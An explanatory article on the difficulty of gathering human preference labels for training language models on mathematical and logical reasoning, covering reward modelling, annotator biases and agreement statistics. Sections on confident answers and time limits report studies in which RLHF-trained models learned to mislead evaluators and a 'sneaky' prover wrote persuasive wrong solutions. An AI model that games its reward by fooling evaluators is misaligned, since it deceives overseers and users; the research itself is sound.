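# Difficulties of collecting human preference data for training language models on logical and mathematical reasoning

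## What is preference data, and how does it train a language model?

Preference data records which of two or more answers to the same prompt a judge prefers. Developers use it to shape a language model after pre-training, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. A pre-trained model continues text in the manner of its sources, good or bad, and preference data adds information about which continuations people want. The best-known method of training on preference data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF suits qualities such as tone, which people recognise easily but struggle to define. It is less suited to mathematics and logic, because an answer there is right or wrong regardless of what its reader prefers.

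Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn a high numerical reward. Somebody has to define the reward, and a definition that looks sensible can reward the wrong behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng et al., 2023) gives examples from games, where agents have collected intermediate rewards without reaching the goal, or quit early to avoid losing points. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the hand-written reward with one inferred from human judgements. Two groups of researchers independently proposed the core idea in 2011, under the name preference-based reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces RLHF's roots further back, to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

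### From a choice to a trained model

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a system to control simulated robots and play Atari games. They showed contractors two video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. Contractors typically took three to five seconds to answer. The system learned most of the tasks from between fifteen minutes and five hours of this feedback, and learned to make a simulated robot do a backflip from about an hour. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of scores because people found comparing easier in some domains, and the results were equally useful.

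The method was meant for tasks where a person can recognise good behaviour without being able to demonstrate it. For example, few people could write down a formula for a backflip, but almost anyone can see which of two attempts came closer. People can't judge a page of algebra in two seconds, as they can a backflip.

With language models, written answers take the place of the clips. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides the process into four steps, which in a typical case look like this:

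1. The developer samples two answers to the same prompt, and an annotator (a person paid to judge model answers) picks the better one.
2. If several annotators judged the same pair, the developer combines their choices, for instance by majority vote.
3. The developer fits a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, so that preferred answers tend to get higher numbers.
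4. The language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable.

Reinforcement learning needs scores for far more behaviour than people could watch or read, so the reward model extrapolates from a small sample of human judgements. Christiano and colleagues, for example, collected human feedback on less than 1% of their agents' interactions. In step four, the language model is trained only on the reward model's estimates of the annotators' judgements.

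Step three needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Only the gap between the scores matters. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points between two players gives the odds of one beating the other. For each comparison in the data, training then tries to reduce the loss

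$$L = -\ln P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The predicted probability that the annotator picks A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. If the annotator picks A, the loss is 0.31, and training widens the gap a little. If the annotator picks B, the loss is 1.31, and training raises B's score and lowers A's. The gradient is larger when the choice is less expected, with a magnitude of 0.73 on each score if the annotator picks B and 0.27 if the annotator picks A. Neither formula has a term for whether the answers are correct.

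Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, trains the language model directly on the annotators' choices, including the mistaken ones, without a separate reward model. It scores each answer by how much the logarithm of the probability the model gives it has changed since this training began, and applies the Bradley–Terry loss to those scores.

### What there is to label in a piece of reasoning

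A model's answer to a mathematical question usually includes a reasoning trace, the written steps leading to the final answer. Many datasets store the correct result, called a reference answer, so that a program can compare the model's final answer with it. This comparison is the simplest automatic check; others run a solver or verify a formal proof. Where such a check exists, a developer can use its result as the reward and does not need a model of human preference. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

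A school algebra problem can show the different kinds of label. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) uses this one to illustrate the labelling interface for PRM800K, a large collection of human judgements on single steps. The task is to find the numerator of a fraction that is equivalent to 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator.

If the numerator is x, the denominator is 3x − 7, so x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. Cross-multiplying gives 5x = 2(3x − 7) = 6x − 14, so x = 14. The fraction is 14/35, which reduces to 2/5.

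An outcome label applies only to the final answer, or to the solution as a whole. In this example, 14 is right and any other answer is wrong, so a program can assign the label at almost no cost. A step label applies to one step of the trace. Lightman and colleagues had labellers grade steps as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step was correct, reasonable in context and contained only computations that are easy to verify. A positive step also made progress towards the solution. All other steps were negative. The labellers saw the correct final answer, which could help them clear up misunderstandings, but not a worked solution, which might have biased them towards one route.

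Outcome labels and step labels can conflict on the same trace. Suppose a model takes the 2 from "2/5" and the 7 from the sentence about the denominator, multiplies them for no stated reason and writes 14. An answer matcher would accept the solution because 14 is correct, but a careful labeller would reject the multiplication as unjustified. Lightman and colleagues call such solutions false positives and acknowledge that their automatic grading let some through.

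A preference is a third kind of record, and an odd one for mathematics, because it shows which of two traces was preferred but not whether either is correct. Both might be wrong, or both right. Developers' datasets commonly label the two answers "chosen" and "rejected", but a "chosen" answer isn't necessarily correct.

### Taste and correctness

When an annotator chooses the better of two poems about autumn, the model is meant to learn that preference. If readers like the first poem, a model that writes more poems like it has succeeded, because there is no correct answer for the readers to get wrong. But a proof is valid or invalid before anyone reads it, so an annotator's choice between two proofs is a measurement of a fact and can be wrong.

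Coyne similarly divides the questions put to annotators by whether an objective fact settles the answer. No such fact settles whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, but the accuracy of its advice on a medication dose is a factual matter, and Coyne treats the annotator's judgement of it as evidence about the fact. Mathematical correctness is also a factual matter.

Questions of taste are a little less distinct from questions of correctness than the example of the poem suggests. The OpenAI researchers who built InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, wrote in 2022 that they were aligning it to their own preferences as designers of the study. An annotator could therefore get even a question of tone "wrong" by misjudging what the researchers wanted. The researchers could correct that mistake by explaining their preferences, but whether a proof is valid doesn't depend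 on what they prefer.

Coyne argues that for a factual question, developers should choose annotators for their expertise, and that agreement between annotators is a sign that they are converging on the truth. For a question about what a community finds offensive, a representative group matters more than an expert one, and disagreement is part of what the developer wants to measure. The case for majority voting also depends on the kind of question. For factual questions, it rests on Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that a larger group is more likely to reach the right verdict if its members judge independently and each is right more often than not. When most annotators make the same error, a larger group makes the wrong verdict more likely.

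In practice, a single choice often mixes the two. If annotators are asked which answer is more helpful, they can weigh correctness, coherence, complexity and length however they like. Coyne recommends that developers split such judgements into separate dimensions and collect each one in the way that suits it. For a mathematical answer, that would mean asking separately whether it is right and whether it is well explained, and keeping the replies apart.

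Taste is not necessarily easier for a reward model to learn than correctness. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested reward models on pairs of texts, including creative writing, after removing differences in grammar, factual accuracy and length. The standard type of reward model agreed with the human preference 52.7% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance, although such models reach 95% on an established benchmark that emphasises factual errors, safety violations and failures to follow instructions. So a preference about writing can be a good label and still be very hard to predict. With proofs, a reward model could predict a person's preference perfectly and still misjudge the proof, if that person was mistaken.

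### When the annotator picks the wrong answer

Suppose a model gives two answers to the fraction problem. The first is laid out like a textbook solution. It names the variable, puts each equation on its own line, explains every step in a full sentence and boxes the result. But halfway down it wrongly expands 2(3x − 7) as 6x − 7 and gets x = 7. Substituting 7 back into the fraction would reveal the error, since the denominator would be 14 and 7/14 is 1/2.

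The second answer uses no algebra and reaches the correct result by clumsy trial and error. Starting with 10 gives 10/23, about 0.43, which is too big. Using 20 gives 20/53, about 0.38, which is too small. The fraction for 15 is still slightly too small, and the answer stops at 14, which gives 14/35.

The annotator picks the first answer. They may have skimmed it and missed the slip, or they may have seen the slip and still thought the algebra more useful to a student than a run of guesses. Either way, the stored record lists the first answer as chosen and the second as rejected.

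With the scores from the earlier example, suppose the reward model starts by ranking the answers correctly, giving 2 to the clumsy answer and 1 to the polished one. The annotator's choice then produces the larger loss, 1.31. If training could adjust the two scores directly and one step moved each by the full 0.73, the polished answer would rise to 1.73 and the clumsy one would fall to 1.27. That single comparison would reverse the ranking, and the reward model would now predict that an annotator prefers the wrong answer 61% of the time.

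A real reward model changes less in one step, but the update also affects its scores for other answers. All the scores depend on the same weights, so raising the score of this answer also raises the scores of similar ones, and the loss does not specify which similarities matter. The update might favour boxed results, penalise trial and error, or affect only answers to this equation. Over thousands of comparisons, the model learns to reward features that are more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones. If annotators tend to miss errors in well-presented work, those features will include good presentation.

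Collecting more judgements of the same kind does not correct a bias towards polished answers. If 60 out of 100 annotators prefer a polished but wrong answer to a correct one, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln(60/40), about 0.41, in favour of the wrong answer. With 60,000 out of 100,000, the gap is the same, and the developer can only be more certain of it. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that any choice was random. That accounts for mistakes that are equally likely to favour either answer, but not for a consistent preference for polish.

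Step four then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Kaufmann and colleagues list the possibility that a model may learn to exploit errors in human judgement among the contested points about RLHF. This could happen without any intention to deceive, because if polished wrong answers score well, ordinary training makes them more common.

Reward models in use make mistakes of this kind, even on easy problems. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems with numerical answers. *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (2025) compared several reward models' scores for model-written GSM8K solutions with their scores for the dataset's own correct solutions. The worst reward model, the original version of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, had an error rate above 12% and frequently scored an incorrect solution above the correct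 one, though its next version did much better. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) reports that the scores of correct and incorrect GSM8K answers overlapped heavily. To build a clean test set, the researchers therefore kept only pairs in which the correct answer led by at least 2 points. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry scale, a 2-point lead corresponds to an 88% probability that the correct answer is preferred.

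These results may not be the annotators' fault, because a reward model that is bad at arithmetic can misjudge it even when people labelled its data carefully. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), a study of the human votes behind language model leaderboards, gives more direct evidence about people. It looked at 2,143 comparisons on questions with definite answers, used two language models to grade correctness, and kept only the cases where both graders agreed. People picked the correct answer as the winner only 74% of the time. The other 26% may include votes that named no winner, and the two graders may have shared some errors. But when both answers were correct, people still picked a winner 56% of the time, and on mathematical problems their choices varied with the style of the explanation as well as its correctness.

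## Why do people misjudge mathematical and logical reasoning?

People misjudge solutions because they lose track of long arguments, trust conclusions that sound true, don't know enough mathematics, take confident writing for accuracy, or run out of time. Most of the evidence comes from psychology and mathematics education, or from experiments with reading-comprehension questions and computer programs, so applying it to annotators who compare model-written proofs takes some inference.

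### Small lapses in a long solution

One weak sentence barely makes an essay worse, but a proof with one invalid step doesn't prove its conclusion, however sound the other steps are. A reader therefore has to judge every step on which the conclusion depends.

Suppose a reader judges each step correctly 98% of the time, and a lapse at one step makes a lapse at another neither more nor less likely. The chance of getting through a solution of n steps without a lapse is then

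$$P(\text{no lapse}) = 0.98^n$$

This comes to 82% for 10 steps, about 55% for 30 and about 30% for 60.

The assumption that lapses are independent is not quite true. A reader who misunderstands a definition in the second line may misjudge every later step that uses it. This concentrates lapses in fewer readings, so at the same average rate, more than 55% of readings of a 30-step solution would be free of them. Tiredness reduces this share because it raises the lapse rate towards the end.

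If all 30 steps are sound, a single lapse makes the reader reject a correct solution, which happens 45% of the time. If exactly one step is bad, the reader accepts the solution only by missing that step and objecting to no other, which happens about 1% of the time. Readers like this would be far too strict. Real readers often accept arguments they should reject, as the experiments below show, so evenly spread carelessness can't be the whole explanation, and many readers probably don't check every step.

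### Believing the conclusion

In logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. People find it hard to judge validity separately from whether the conclusion is in fact true, a difficulty psychologists call belief bias. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) measured it in three experiments with students at Plymouth Polytechnic, reported in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*.

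The students judged syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. For example, if no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, then some cigarettes are not addictive. This argument is valid, though most people would call its conclusion false. The same premises do not imply that some addictive things are not cigarettes. That conclusion is obviously true in the real world, but the premises would still hold if the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes.

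In the first experiment, 24 students each read four passages of about 80 words, with the premises scattered among other remarks. They had to assume that everything in the passage was true and decide whether a given conclusion necessarily followed. The later experiments used the same kind of problem. The table shows how often students accepted each type of argument.

| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
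|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (24 students) | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| 2 (64 students) | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| 3 (32 students) | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions twice as often as valid arguments with unbelievable ones. The second experiment tested whether the surrounding prose was distracting them, but a group that saw only the premises showed the same pattern. In the third, the instructions stressed that students should answer "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed logically, but they were still right only 43% of the time when logic and belief conflicted. Logic did have some influence, since students accepted unbelievable conclusions far more often when the argument was valid.

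Recordings of students thinking aloud give some idea of how this happens. Students who mentioned the premises before the conclusion accepted invalid but believable arguments 54% of the time, compared with 73% for those who mentioned only the conclusion. Students worked from premises to conclusion in only about a quarter of the recordings.

One possible explanation is that people check an argument more thoroughly when they doubt its conclusion. Evans and colleagues considered this but thought the difference in the recordings was too small to support it. After further experiments, however, Barston came to favour it in *An Investigation into Belief Biases in Reasoning* (1986). Barston also found that belief still mattered more for invalid arguments after extended instruction in how to interpret the logical task.

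An annotator may have no prior opinion on whether a numerator is 14, so belief bias is more likely to matter when the annotator recognises a theorem or has seen the reference answer. Lightman and colleagues' labellers could see the correct final answer, which could have made poor reasoning that led to it look better than it was.

*General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) includes a solution that reaches the correct answer despite errors in its steps. In the problem, tickets cost $40 each, and a buyer of twelve gets 5% off every ticket after the tenth. The solution correctly works out a discount of $2 per discounted ticket, but restates it as $0.02. It then calculates $480 minus two discounts of $2 as $478, yet gives the final total as $476. A reader who already knew that the answer was $476 would have little reason to check the earlier steps closely.

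### What expertise changes

Mathematical training helps, but students can get quite far in a mathematics degree without learning to judge proofs reliably. In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) asked eight undergraduates specialising in mathematics or secondary school mathematics teaching to judge four student-written arguments for the theorem that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n. Only one was a valid proof. The students tended to focus on surface features, and Selden and Selden describe their ability to recognise a proof as very limited. Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, reports that the students began at chance level and improved when the interviewer's questions made them reflect.

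A reader who checks only the algebra in a proof can easily miss that it proves the wrong statement. Suppose someone tries to prove that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n. They start with n = 3k, square it to get n² = 9k², and point out that 3 divides 9k². Every line is correct, but the argument proves the converse, that if 3 divides n, then 3 divides n².

Weber also describes an experiment in which thirteen mathematics undergraduates judged a flawed proof in real analysis, the rigorous theory behind calculus. Six rejected it, but only two of them for a legitimate mathematical reason. The other four would have given correct labels for bad reasons, and a dataset that stores only verdicts would not distinguish them from the first two. In another experiment, trainee primary teachers accepted flawed arguments in a traditional two-column layout and rejected valid proofs written as paragraphs.

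Weber studied eight research mathematicians. They correctly judged the four arguments that the undergraduates had struggled to judge, and six of them finished all four in less than ten minutes. Weber then gave them up to four harder number theory arguments, at the level of an advanced undergraduate course. None of them did research in number theory. After 45 minutes, five of the eight had reached only the first two arguments. Thinking aloud may have slowed them down, but at that pace an annotator could compare only one pair of proofs in 45 minutes.

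Experts also disagree with each other. *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013) reports that 109 research-active mathematicians disagreed substantially over whether a purported proof in undergraduate calculus was valid. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Those who rejected it were more confident, but those who accepted it usually kept their verdict after hearing an objection other mathematicians had raised. The paper concludes that mathematicians do not share a single standard of validity.

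That conclusion may be too broad. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, gave 94 mathematicians five arguments to judge and found strong agreement on typical proofs. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, but they regarded both as atypical and knew that colleagues might see them differently. The calculus argument may also have been a borderline case.

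Two competent annotators might label the same proof differently without either making a mistake, because written proofs leave out steps and mathematicians can differ over which gaps a reader should be able to fill. Their judgment can also depend on who they think wrote the proof. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians judged six arguments that the researchers attributed either to fellow mathematicians or to undergraduates, and their evaluations of identical arguments changed with the supposed author. Annotators usually know that a model wrote what they are reading, and they may apply yet another standard to it.

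### Confident and well-presented answers

An annotator who can't follow an argument often still has to submit a choice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, review decades of survey research in which people answered questions on which they had no real opinion, partly to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. They focus mainly on questions of value, and they accept that people's judgements are more stable when one answer is clearly better. But when two difficult proofs are compared, it may be clear only to an expert which is better, and other annotators have little to judge by except how the proofs are written.

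*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how much tone affects such judgements. Language models wrote summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious and to use either complex or simple language. One group of online workers rated the overall quality of the answers, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were. The researchers also checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error, to estimate how many there really were.

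The workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them when the answer was assertive. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers' own checks found fewer. Overall quality ratings rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68), although this doesn't show which caused the other. Complex language had no significant effect on the workers' estimates of factual errors.

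Asking workers separately about accuracy may not fully solve this problem. Hosking and colleagues included some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant but no less factual, and the instructions told workers to judge facts in absolute terms. Workers still marked them as containing more factual errors. They seem to have let a general impression that an answer was bad affect their other judgements.

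None of these texts were mathematical, and the researchers who designed the experiment also checked the errors. But votes on mathematical problems in *Who Defines "Best"?* also varied with the style of the explanation, so presentation probably influences judgements of mathematics too.

Training on human judgements can make the problem worse. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two models that were small even by the standards of the time. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other wrote Python programs. Both tasks had known correct answers, so the researchers could tell when a person misjudged a model's output.

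The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model. One used a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, made without a time limit. The other used a reward model trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on pairs of model answers. For the programming task, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model. People in a pilot had mostly judged programs by running a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset.

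Thirty-five experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python then judged outputs from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program. They could run the programs on their own tests, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before training | Wrong verdicts, after | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after |
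|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs after the models were trained, although the models had barely become more accurate. In the first row of the table, the evaluators' judgments after training were less accurate than chance. This wasn't due to a lack of effort, since they used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on those from before training.

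The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators therefore relied more on their own tests, and incorrect programs often passed all of these tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in the dataset. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests, but it was tidier and its mistake was easy to find.

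For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for actual correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, so the damage seems to come from flaws in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The experiment didn't test mathematics, but the programming result is probably the closer parallel, since a program, like a mathematical argument, can look plausible and work in simple cases but be wrong in general.

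### Time limits and legibility

Rewarding a model only for correct final answers can make its solutions hard for people to follow, because nothing in the reward encourages clarity. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on grade-school mathematics. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each question in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, even when the final answer was right.

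For OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), researchers asked 75 contractors to judge whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each. They excluded four people whose verdicts were no better than chance, and collected 15,983 judgements. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors on heavily optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. Accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking is most useful.

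To make solutions easier to check, Kirchner and colleagues used a prover–verifier game, in which a large model (the prover) writes solutions for a much smaller one (the verifier) to judge. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to predict which solutions are correct, using a mixture of right and wrong ones from earlier rounds.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the "sneaky" role, it earns reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing.

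The next verifier is then trained on these sneaky solutions, so the same errors no longer fool it and the prover has to find subtler ones. In OpenAI's example, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In the first round, the sneaky solution multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. By the third, it gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. The arithmetic is now correct but the first multiplier is wrong, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the mistake.

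By the end of training, contractors could judge the helpful solutions about as well as those of the original model. The prover had also become more accurate, but it improved only about half as much as it did when trained for correctness alone. The researchers call this smaller gain a legibility tax. They also found that people became worse at judging the sneaky solutions over the rounds. That result is weaker because it comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected it.

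Kirchner and colleagues suggested that developers might avoid the legibility tax by separating the task of solving a problem from the task of making the solution easy to check. Kim and Lee (2026) take this approach in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They first train a solver to be as accurate as possible, then train a second model to translate its solutions into a form that is easy to check. If the translator quietly repaired a bad step, an annotator who saw only the translation could approve reasoning that the solver never did.

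The contractors had an unusually tight time limit, and their problems were easy by the standards of current models. With more time, people might regain some of the accuracy they lost on school problems. People also need more time for harder mathematics, even when its author is trying to be clear, as Weber's mathematicians showed.

### Is checking easier than solving?

For some problems, checking an answer is plainly easier than finding one, which may help annotators despite these difficulties. Many proposals for supervising capable models rely on the idea that checking is easier. Finding the numerator in the earlier fraction problem takes some algebra, but checking 14 takes one substitution. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes some searching, while multiplying 83 by 97 takes a few seconds.

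In both cases, the checker can test the answer directly, but many answers don't allow this. If a model answers that an equation has no whole-number solutions, or that a route is the shortest possible, the checker has no single number to substitute and needs an argument that covers every case. If the answer is a count, such as the number of ways to seat ten guests under certain rules, the quickest reliable check may be to solve the problem again. Even then, the checker learns only whether the final answer is right, not whether the model's reasoning was.

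A complete proof makes checking easier because the reader can take one step at a time. But when a proof doesn't give the reason for a step, the reader has to work out which principle the author had in mind and whether it holds. Weber found that mathematicians sometimes constructed rigorous proofs of their own while validating someone else's. Checking a proof can therefore involve solving part of the problem, and following another person's unusual approach can take longer than finding a familiar one.

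The difficulty of checking a solution also depends on how it was produced. Kirchner and colleagues define checkability by two conditions. Completeness means that the helpful prover always produces correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, including those from a prover of the same kind trying to fool it. A person who judges clear, correct solutions well can still accept incorrect ones. Wen's evaluators accepted 30% of the wrong programs the model wrote before training and 48% of those it wrote afterward, although the problems and the evaluators' skills were the same.

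The gap in ability between author and checker also matters. In the prover–verifier game, training worked when the verifier used about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. At one ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues say that poorly chosen training settings might explain both failures.

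Collecting preference data is harder still because the annotator has to check two solutions. If the question has a single numerical answer and the solutions disagree, substituting one answer into the problem may be enough to choose between them. With two proofs of the same theorem, finding a flaw in the first doesn't show that the second is sound, so the annotator has to read both to the end. If both are flawed, the annotator has to decide which mistake is worse, and there may be no mathematical basis for that decision.

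## How far do annotators agree with each other?

Annotators agree closely when a solution contains a clear mistake, but much less when the final answer is right and they have to decide whether the reasoning is sound. Developers rarely have a trusted label for a piece of reasoning, so they usually give some solutions to two or more people and count how often the labels match. This count can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other.

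### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two annotators each label 100 solutions without reading them, calling 90 sound and 10 flawed at random. On average they will both say "sound" about 81 solutions and both say "flawed" about one, so they agree 82% of the time while knowing nothing. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random at their usual rates. If one annotator labels a share $a$ of the solutions as flawed and the other labels a share $b$ as flawed, then $p_e = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance agreement gives 0. The two annotators who read nothing have $p_o = p_e = 0.82$, so their kappa is 0.

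### 87% agreement and a kappa of .34

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had people check model-written solutions to the grade-school problems in GSM8K. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect or if the model would have to undo it to reach the right answer.

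The researchers first tested candidates on solutions where three of the researchers had agreed about the first major mistake. Candidates had to label at least three out of four correctly, and only 21 of 91 qualified. The researchers then gave 20% of the training problems to more than one annotator and dropped anyone whose agreement rate on those problems was below 75%. This removed 4 of the 21 annotators and 21% of the training labels. When the researchers looked at the disagreements, they found that these four had typically made errors rather than expressed defensible differences of opinion.

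The remaining annotators agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time, with a kappa of .915. These figures slightly overstate agreement, because the researchers measured it on the same problems they had used to decide which annotators to drop. Kappa is almost as high as the raw agreement rate because the solutions averaged about six steps, and two people picking steps at random would seldom pick the same one.

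For the evaluation, annotators judged 200 solutions from each of ten models, all with correct final answers. They agreed on whether the whole solution was sound 87% of the time, but kappa was only .34. Rearranging the formula gives the chance agreement:

$$p_e = \frac{p_o - \kappa}{1 - \kappa} = \frac{0.87 - 0.34}{0.66} \approx 0.80$$

Two annotators would agree 80% of the time by chance if each flagged about 11% of the solutions, since 0.11² + 0.89² is about 0.80. If both flagged at that rate, their verdicts on 100 solutions would look like this on average:

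| | Second annotator: flawed | Second annotator: sound |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: flawed | 4.6 | 6.5 |
| First annotator: sound | 6.5 | 82.4 |

At least one annotator flagged about 18 of the 100 solutions, but fewer than 5 were flagged by both. Most of the 87% agreement therefore comes from solutions that neither annotator flagged.

Uesato and colleagues report each model's error rate as a range, which shows how much the annotators disagreed. An error counts at the low end only if both annotators flagged the solution, and at the high end if either did. For the model with the most accurate final answers, the range is 0.0% to 6.8%, so the annotators flagged some of its solutions but never the same one. Averaged over the ten models, the range is 2.4% to 13.6%.

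Uesato and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to the solutions' correct final answers. The training solutions came from problems that the model tended to get wrong, and a wrong answer often comes from a fairly obvious faulty step. When the answer is right, any flaw may be subtle. In one flagged solution, a leaking boat took on two litres of water for every ten feet rowed. The solution divided 2 by 10 but said the result, 0.2 litres, was the amount for every ten feet instead of every foot. One reader may call that a false statement and another a writing slip. In another case, an annotator rejected a solution because of a blank line before the final answer, although the researchers considered it correct.

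Part of the fall in kappa is arithmetic, however. Suppose each annotator judges any solution correctly 93% of the time, independently of the other. They will agree on 87% of solutions regardless of how many are flawed, but their kappa will be .74 if half the solutions are flawed and .34 if only about 5% are. Uesato's annotators may therefore have been no more careless with the evaluation solutions than with the others.

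The low kappa still matters to anyone who uses the labels. In the second case, each annotator would flag about 11% of the solutions, and about 60% of those flags would be false alarms. Sound solutions far outnumber flawed ones, so even a small error rate on them produces more flags than the real flaws do.

### Where people agree almost perfectly

Annotators disagree very little about some kinds of reasoning. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected reasoning traces from Google's PaLM 2 model and asked people without domain expertise to find the first mistake in each. At least three people read each trace. The traces covered four tasks, with 300 traces per task: sorting words, tracking shuffled objects, multi-step arithmetic and logical deduction.

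The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of annotators and, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha was .996 for logical deduction and at least .979 for every task.

Tyen and colleagues chose the tasks partly because mistakes in them were likely to be unambiguous. In one trace, the model was sorting the words "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity", and at the fourth step it left out "hypochlorite", a mistake anyone can see. GSM8K problems need only simple mathematics, but solving them involves turning everyday sentences into quantities, and an annotator has to decide whether a loosely worded step is false.

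The final answers differed too. In Tyen's data, 255 of the 300 traces for each task had wrong answers, which annotators could take as a sign that the reasoning had probably gone wrong. But this can't explain all of the agreement. For logical deduction, 294 of the 300 traces contained a mistake, so at least 39 of the 45 traces with correct answers must have contained one. With an alpha of .996, annotators can hardly have disagreed about those 39. People can evidently agree that the reasoning behind a right answer is flawed if it is clear enough what a valid step looks like.

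Annotators can disagree even on simple material. For *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting*, eight annotators judged reasoning steps from GSM8K, common-sense questions and coin-flip puzzles. Agreement varied widely between annotators, even on whether the arithmetic was correct, although the researchers had clarified the guidelines after a pilot. They suspected this was because people reason in different styles.

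Annotators agree less on harder mathematics. In *MathDebugger* (2025), a collection of correct and faulty mathematical questions and answers, two trained annotators labelled each item. Their agreement on correctness, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was at least .87 for items based on GSM8K and .72 for items based on MATH, a harder set of competition problems.

### Clearer instructions and expert graders

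Better instructions should reduce disagreement that comes from annotators having different ideas of what counts as an error. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) tested this in *Multimodal RewardBench*, while building a benchmark for reward models that judge answers about images, including mathematical diagrams and charts. Three annotators judged whether each answer was correct. After several pilots and a revision of the instructions, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 61% to 75%.

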